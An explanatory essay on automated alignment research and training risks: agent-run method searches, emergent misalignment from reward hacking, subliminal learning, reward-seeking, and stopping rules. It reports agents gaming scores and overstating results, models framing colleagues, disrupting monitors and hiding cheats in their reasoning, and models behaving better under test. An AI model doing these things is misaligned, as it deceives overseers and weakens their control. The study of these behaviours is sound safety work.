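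Some criteria can't be checked against a factual source. For example, whether advice to a grieving friend should be frank or gentle depends partly on what people value. An experiment could show that people prefer a model's criterion after careful thought, but not that the model was right and they were wrong.

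## AI agents that research training methods

A model's grading criteria are hard to test without an outside standard to compare them with. Training methods are often easier to test, because researchers can train a model with each method and measure which resulting model is better. AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through long, multi-step tasks, can therefore search for better training methods and keep those that raise the score.

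### Nine agents and the weak-to-strong problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker model, the supervisor. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The agents tried to raise the PGR, the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Burns and colleagues' students had achieved a PGR of only about 0.1 on this task.

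Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked in parallel for five days. Each had an isolated workspace, access to a shared forum for posting findings, and a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions it submitted. The agents never saw the true labels directly. After 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model costs, they reached a PGR of 0.97.

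The comparison favours the agents. They could invent methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones, and the agents had many more working hours. They could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they chose their methods using the same test that produced the final score. Some of the 0.97 could therefore come from fitting that test.

The agents needed some direction from people. The researchers suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point to each one, such as reweighting the training examples. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, mostly forms of self-training, and made less progress. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also made the results worse, because it stopped agents from trying an idea in a small test before running a full experiment.

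### How one of the discovered methods works

One method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, corrects the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. Wen and colleagues call it EM posterior, after expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden values (here, the right answers) and estimating how the visible data depend on them. It has five steps:

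1. The untrained strong model compares each pair of responses several times, with different prompt wordings and with the responses in both orders.
2. For each pair, a program records the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. The program uses these features to estimate how reliable the supervisor is on pairs of that kind.
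4. It combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's preference to get a probability that each response is the better one, and adjusts these probabilities so that uncertain labels stay soft.
5. The student trains on these probabilities. The program then repeats the estimates using the student's predictions, and the student trains again, for two rounds in all.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the supervisor prefers response A. Let $q$ be the probability that A is better according to the strong model, $t$ the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and $f$ the chance that it picks A when B is better. Then

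$$P(\text{A is better} \mid \text{supervisor picks A}) = \frac{q\,t}{q\,t + (1-q)\,f}$$

If the strong model gives a probability of $q = 0.3$ that A is better, and the supervisor is reliable on such pairs ($t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$), the probability rises to 0.79. If the supervisor is barely better than guessing ($t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.5$), it rises only to 0.34. This method sets the weight of the strong model's prediction separately for each question, whereas the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used keeps that weight the same for all questions.

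The program can estimate $t$ and $f$ without true labels by treating the strong model's preferences as evidence. If the strong model is almost certain that A is better in 100 similar pairs and the supervisor picks A in 70 of them, $t$ is probably about 0.7. But if the strong model is confidently wrong about a whole class of responses, the program will underestimate the supervisor's reliability there and discard correct labels.

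Some of the other methods were much simpler. One trained the student on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, about three times the researchers' best result, so at least part of the agents' lead came from trying many ordinary ideas rather than finding a very unusual one. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

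### Whether the methods work elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging solutions in mathematics and programming. They allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the best result from the methods people had tuned. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in programming. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

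The researchers also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within random variation. They think the model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked only for an immediate choice between A and B, so letting the model reason first might have produced a stronger signal. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the method with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would perform at that scale.

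Agents also raised their scores in ways that bypassed the weak-to-strong problem. The researchers had predicted none of them, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, but an automatic score is useful only if the easiest way to raise it is to solve the intended problem.

### Training models to avoid ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a larger study that used agents to improve models' behaviour directly. It covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves contrary to what people want. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

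The agents read a survey of earlier research and then proposed training methods. Before each training run, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and a separate copy of Claude checked the code against the rules, which banned copying behaviour from a stronger model and training on the test data. Each run took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

The score combined three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On a benchmark where a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap closed is

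$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{original model}}{1 - \text{original model}}$$

Chen and colleagues combined these shares using the geometric mean, which favors methods that improve on every benchmark. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

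The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure:

| Alignment failure | Behaviour tested | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
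| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | 40% |
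| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure is the best score from many attempts, about 150 in a typical search, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points above the average.

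The tests on new material are better evidence. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also helped in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

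About three-quarters of the methods trained a model partly on its own outputs. For example, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy had the model produce answers that did not defer to the user, then trained it on those answers. The models could already behave better to some extent, and the agents found ways to make them do so more often.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 AI safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in the field for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

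The human researchers submitted each idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs many times. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. This may be more because methods are hard to get right the first time than because the ideas were weak.

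According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception over several searches, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. This compares the best method from each search with the average human idea. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human idea, a much smaller lead.

Chen and colleagues found that agents got similar results in 30 searches that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research, so this shows only that one more suggestion from a person added little.

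In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri had been an independent test for the small models, but here it was the score Sonnet was trying to raise. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

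### Rediscovering a method that people invented

Agents did much worse when Epoch AI asked them to match a published human discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 processor-hours to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

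Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Both also wrote reports that made their methods sound more novel and useful than they were.

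Owen and Bye also tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method, but it still did not match the original result. So the models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

The task had a numerical score, so the lack of one can't explain why these agents did so much worse than Anthropic's. The human standard was much higher, because a published method is the result of a long process of discarding ideas that fail, whereas the 28 researchers had one attempt at each idea. The starting point also mattered, because Sol and Fable had to improve on a strong method, while the models in Anthropic's studies had more room for easy gains. However, this comparison used only one human method, and the result might be different for another.

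Agents have also struggled with less clearly defined projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents could do the engineering in two case studies but were poor judges of what was worth publishing and rarely recovered from dead ends. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on the study, the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and did not fundamentally change their approach afterwards. They responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings instead of looking for better findings.

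### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It published the estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

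IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic made the estimate. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the level of automation.

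A Claude model therefore rated Claude's contribution, and the estimate may be too high because AI judges tend to overrate their own model's work. The rise since February is more reliable if Anthropic used the same method for both months, because a constant bias would affect both figures. The estimate also measures who does the work, not how original or important it is. It is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because Claude could lead a large share of the programming and testing and still be poor at inventing new training methods.

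*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the research group METR, tests more directly how much newer models speed up one kind of research task. People had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. As in Anthropic's experiments, the task had a clear measure of success.

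### Errors that nobody detects

Other parts of alignment research have no such measure. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that agents could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge.

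For example, a researcher may have to decide how much a test of honesty in simple conversations reveals about how a model will behave when it runs a company's computers. No test score can settle that question. People make mistakes about such questions too, but Bowkis and colleagues think the mistakes of AI agents will be harder to find, partly because of how developers train the agents. If raters penalise the errors they notice, training removes those errors and leaves the ones they miss.

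Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a file used to test for scheming, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can review carefully, and later agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Even if every result is sound, people can combine the results badly. Suppose researchers initially think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies each double the odds that it is safe. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, and the risk that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten studies depend on one assumption about how models work, and there is still a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong and the studies provide no evidence either way.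 The risk is then about 5%, fifty times as high. Agents that share the same parameters and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous model. They are writing about future agents doing harder work, and they accept that people can still catch many of the errors current models make. Epoch AI's reviewers, for instance, found the inflated claims, but they had to check each result.

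Chen and colleagues partly agree. They say their findings may not extend to research that is hard to judge, and they consider their own task safer to automate because methods are judged by benchmarks chosen in advance. The first version of their paper said the judge was "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", but the later version dropped this wording. The change is sensible, because people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide what the results show about a model in use. If agents eventually design the benchmarks as well, a flaw in one could affect every method that other agents develop with it.

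Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will help train agents on these harder tasks. For example, a person's imperfect judgements of research plans could serve as the weak labels. But developers would have no true labels to check whether the methods still worked on such tasks. Bowkis and colleagues see the same problem in any plan to train agents on easy tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to hard ones. Breaking a hard judgement into easier parts could help, but some parts would still require judgement, and someone would have to work out how their uncertainties are related.

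One proposal is to study the problem using tasks whose right answers are known but hidden from the people or agents being tested. Non-experts could supervise agents on questions that experts can settle, or agents could attempt research that people finished after the agents' training data ends. Epoch AI's test used the second approach, and its reviewers could recognise an overstated result because they already knew what a real improvement looked like.

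## How training can change a model's aims, and which decisions stay with people

When AI agents help write the labels, rewards and tests, people control training only as long as they can tell what it rewards and can change it. They can lose that control even if no model escapes or resists its developers. For example, a company could own all the computers and be able to switch them off, but still not know what its latest round of training had reinforced.

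Training can give a model aims, as well as abilities, that nobody specified. An aim here is a result that a model's behaviour tends to bring about in many situations, whatever happens inside the network. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that earned reward for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Either behaviour would have earned the same score in training.

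### How cheating on one task can spread to others

A model is reward hacking when, for example, it exploits a flaw in a programming test to pass without solving the problem. Developers can repair the test, but the damage may extend beyond that task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved on unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, using "emergent" in its broad sense of something nobody built in.

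MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave the models information about the cheats. In one version of the experiment, they described the cheats in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they had the model read invented documents about the cheats, such as news articles and research papers. The models then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where the cheats worked. Reading the documents did not by itself make the models misbehave more, which suggests that practising the cheats caused the change.

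Outsiders could not repeat this exactly, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters or the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with open models. The version with documents had four steps:

1. They trained each model on about 70,000 invented documents that described three cheats.
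2. They taught it to follow instructions, using 100,000 ordinary examples.
3. They applied reinforcement learning to programming problems on which the cheats worked.
4. They compared the result with a model that had the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled.

The Olmo models, from a family whose whole training process is public, learned to cheat in every run. The table shows how often they then misbehaved on two of the six tests, and the average over all six.

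| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, the test about framing a colleague accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. The model had become much more willing to do one bad thing but had not become bad in general. The smaller model's score also drifted up when the cheats were disabled, so only the larger model showed a clear increase. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, the method that first revealed emergent misalignment, and its average rose by about four points.

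Other results were less consistent. Two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI never learned to cheat from the documents alone. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with a prompt that described the cheats, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat, but it misbehaved significantly less than before. In two of the four models, the documents raised misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning began, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen, so some of the apparent effect of cheating may come from reading about it. The models also read these documents in a very concentrated form. Anthropic considers the large volume of such text a key limitation of its own related experiment.

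Cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour in models from outside Anthropic, but it doesn't do so reliably, and nobody has yet established why it happens in some cases and not others.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

One possible explanation for the spread is that a model learns from its training what kind of character it should be. In pre-training text, people who cheat often also lie and shift blame. Reinforcing the cheating may make the rest of that pattern more likely too, much as weak labels can bring out a skill that a strong model already has.

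If this is right, the same cheat should do less harm when the rules allow it. A student who copies an answer because the teacher asked them to has not learned to be dishonest. Developers can try this by stating in the training prompt that the shortcut is allowed, which is called inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced the spread of misbehaviour.

The institute's results are much less clear. Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model six times with different instructions, which ranged from asking it to cheat to calling cheating misaligned. It learned to cheat every time, soonest when they asked it to and latest when they told it not to. The model framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often with inoculation prompts, which are meant to make such behavior less common. But Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed with a reader that the rates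 were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

Even if permission works, the developers still end up with a model that cheats, and it may start cheating sooner. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, accepts this tradeoff in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. It tentatively proposes that developers give the model a harmless desire for reward in advance, so that any cheating strengthens that desire instead of a more dangerous motive.

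A fix can also appear to work when it has only narrowed the conditions under which a model misbehaves. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. Developers therefore need to test a fixed model in settings unlike those they used to fix it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

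A model can also acquire a trait without practising it or reading about it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection to it. They found this between models with the same starting point. For example, a teacher model instructed to love cats writes thousands of number sequences, such as "845, 778, 982". After a filter removes everything except the numbers, a student model trained on them may name the cat as its favourite animal.

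Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, cite a proposed explanation: a network can't raise the probability of one token without affecting others. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same parameters can match those numbers by making a similar internal change, which also makes "cat" more likely. In a network with different parameters, matching the numbers needn't have the same side effect.

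Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on how developers fine-tune the student. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap method that leaves the original parameters $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables of numbers, $r$ (the rank) sets how thin they are, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but with $r = 8$, the correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers.

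Without any training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as which animal it liked best. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Across the animals tested, the effect disappeared when training could change all the parameters. This would make sense if training at a medium rank can match the numbers only by giving the model the teacher's general tendency, while a model with more freedom can learn the numbers separately.

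The effect also depended on the opening instruction. The student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of answers when its name in that instruction was ChatGPT in both training and testing, but in 1% or fewer when the name was changed to Qwen for testing.

This is partly reassuring for developers who use models to train their successors, but Nief and colleagues studied harmless preferences in small open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those cases too.

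Self-training carries the highest risk of passing on hidden traits, because the model that writes the data (the teacher) and the model that learns from it (the student) start out the same. Most of the methods that Anthropic's agents found for reducing misbehaviour trained a model partly on its own outputs. Reading the data, or filtering it with another model, can't rule out a hidden trait, so developers also have to test the student. They could train a second student from a different starting point on the same data and compare the two. If a trait appears only in the student that shares the teacher's starting point, it probably didn't come from the visible content.

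Most unwanted traits, however, can pass to the student in a more obvious way. If a teacher overrates confident answers, its high scores will train the student to be confident.

### Models that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, an aim that training could produce even with well-made data. A reward-seeking model does what it expects its grader to reward, even if users or developers want something else. In one test, they asked a late version of an OpenAI model for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

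Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may hack rewards by skipping difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without representing the grader at all. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as good behaviour earns reward.

It is hard to measure whether a model is following its grader's preferences, because other causes can produce the same behavior. Suppose researchers train a model on documents that say graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, and the model starts to use more of them. It might be following the grader's preferences, but it might also have inferred that users like list comprehensions, or the documents might have made them more prominent to the model.

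To separate these explanations, Højmark and colleagues set the grader against someone else. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader wanted list comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership wanted ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write list comprehensions:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader wants them} - \text{rate when the leadership wants them}$$

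If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero if neither the grader's nor the leadership's wishes affect the model, and negative if the model follows the leadership. Both sets of documents discuss list comprehensions equally, so a gap can't come from one set mentioning them more.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which trained for ability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, so the model did not just become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

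The researchers also checked the measure on models whose aims they knew. An open model's average gap rose from 33 points to 86 after Redwood Research trained it to cheat. The researchers had trained three other models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, each showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to please.

The same method gave a more worrying result for honesty. In one test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the job without it. The documents indicated either that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. Swapping these preferences had little effect on the early version of o3 but a large effect on the late one.

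A good score on an honesty test is therefore weaker evidence about such a model. Suppose 10% of the models a developer might produce are reward-seeking, and a model with the intended aims passes a test 95% of the time. If a reward-seeking model passes only half the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is reward-seeking from 10% to about 5.5%. If a reward-seeking model can tell what the test rewards and also passes 95% of the time, the chance stays at 10%, however carefully the developer runs the test.

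More training against bad behaviour may not help, because it could change what the model expects the grader to reward without changing its aim. But these results come from a single run, and the model behaved this way after researchers had given it artificial information about its grader. The results don't show how often a finished product with safety training would do the same.

### Why more varied training may favour reward-seeking

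*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning should select for thinking about reward. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes this more likely.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each success makes the way of thinking behind it 10% more likely, and training produces 100 successes. With only one kind of task, a habit that suits the task and the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards could each receive all 100 boosts, so whichever started out more common would stay ahead. With ten kinds of task, each specialised habit receives 10 boosts and grows by a factor of $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$, while the general strategy could still receive all 100 and grow by a factor of $1.1^{100} \approx 14{,}000$. It could overtake the habits even if it started out thousands of times rarer. The calculation exaggerates the effect, since a rare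 strategy gets few chances to succeed, but the direction seems right.

In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate however low its starting probability, if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

If the hypothesis is right, it creates a problem for developers, because variety in training also helped robots and small programming models handle unfamiliar tasks. The same pressure could produce both general abilities and general aims. The prediction still needs a direct test, such as training some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, then measuring the grader gap in each.

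Such a test could miss similar aims. *Fitness-Seekers*, by Redwood Research, argues that training could plausibly produce several motives, including a wish for reward on the current task, and that these motives carry different risks.

### A penalty that made cheating harder to see

Developers often look for unwanted aims in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because that reasoning may reveal a shortcut. Penalties used in training can damage this evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well. According to the report's figures, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share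 of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 went unmentioned, compared with about 46 of the 126. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, but it comes from a single comparison, and the run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model.

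Written reasoning can also lose its value even when nobody penalises it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only its final answers. To check whether the model used its reasoning, they cut it short at each point and made the model answer at once. If the answer was already as likely after the first few words as at the end, the rest of the reasoning had not contributed to it. On this measure, the reasoning became less important in 19 of the 40 tasks. In 17, another model became less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The reasoning reliably improved only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points, probably because the model could solve many of the other puzzles without it.

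Giving the model a few good worked examples before reinforcement learning largely fixed this, and so did an extra reward for reasoning that the answer depended on and that another model could follow. But neither method checks whether the model discloses a shortcut in its reasoning. Given Google's experience, developers would need to find out whether it does before they reward or penalise anything in the reasoning.

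### The final test, the anchor and the right to stop

People can keep some decisions for themselves even when models do most of the work. The most obvious is the final test, which should not be used to choose the training methods, the criteria or the model version. Otherwise the test becomes another score to raise, as Petri did when Claude Sonnet 5 optimised training data against it.

A final test also becomes less reliable if developers keep retrying. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing. If developers make 20 versions that all keep the flaw, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$. After a failed test, people should therefore look for the cause and then use a new test, not just retrain until a version passes.

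People outside the company can run some of these tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

People can also decide which part of the training standard stays fixed. True labels for a small share of problems kept self-training stable, and fixed judges slowed the build-up of bad grading criteria. But fixing part of the standard also preserves any mistakes in it, such as a wrong criterion in a physicians' rubric. So the useful rule is probably that people can change that part but the model in training can't. An agent could propose a correction, and a person could accept it after checking evidence that the agent didn't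 produce.

The last decision is whether to stop a training run or reject a finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, promises safeguards at three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during use by staff, and protection against misuse and misalignment after public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, gives some of the details. Training runs have no internet connection, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

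Deciding to give that order takes longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in August, automated monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. Requiring a pause when staff are unsure is sensible, but the rule helps only with problems that the monitoring detects.

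OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those made for aircraft or nuclear power stations. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI.

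Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

### Whether these decisions are enough

The argument that these decisions suffice starts with the fact that people often control things they couldn't have made. A medicines regulator can reject a drug without knowing how its chemists found it, as long as the trial was fair. Similarly, people needn't understand every label or training method if they can test the result independently and refuse to use it. Mathematicians accept a long proof in this way when a computer has checked it and they have read the statement it proves.

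The experiments also give this side some support, because people used them to find each problem in this section before anyone reported serious harm from it, and in some cases to find a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues' measure works on versions saved during training, so developers could stop a run when the grader gap starts to rise instead of waiting for the finished model. Stopping is also practical, at least for a short time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August 2026, and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

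The opposing argument is that each decision depends on evidence that training can make unreliable. A regulator can rely on a drug trial because the drug acts the same whether or not it is being tested, but Golechha and colleagues found hints that a model may not. A misaligned model misbehaved less when they added a line to the prompt indicating that it was being tested, and this line reduced misbehavior more than telling the model to behave well. They tested only two models and aren't confident in the effect. If the effect is real, people would be approving models based on a final test that measures only how they behave in tests.

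An anchor is similarly limited to what people can judge, so it is weakest for research that is hard to check, where agents' mistakes may go undetected. The developers could extend it by trusting a model's judgement on the rest, but then part of the anchor would come from the kind of system it was meant to hold in place.

The right to stop has a different weakness, because using it can hurt those who hold it. When OpenAI paused, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. It proposes that all developers be required to show adequate safeguards before their models pass certain levels of ability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer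 would pass it.

The argument that keeping the three decisions with people is enough is convincing where people can independently recognise a good result, as with proofs, working programs and questions with known answers. It is much weaker for honesty or good judgement in untested situations, because the decisions are only as good as the evidence behind them. All three mainly protect people's ability to change what training rewards. They do less to protect the ability to tell what it rewards, which developers could lose even if every stop control still worked.

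People therefore have reason to protect the evidence as carefully as the decisions. Developers can avoid penalizing a model's written reasoning, as Google now tries to do, and measure the model's aims at several points during training. They can also save earlier versions of the model and record what each reward was applied to. Rejecting a model prevents its release but doesn't reveal which reward went wrong, and without those records the next model may well learn the same thing.
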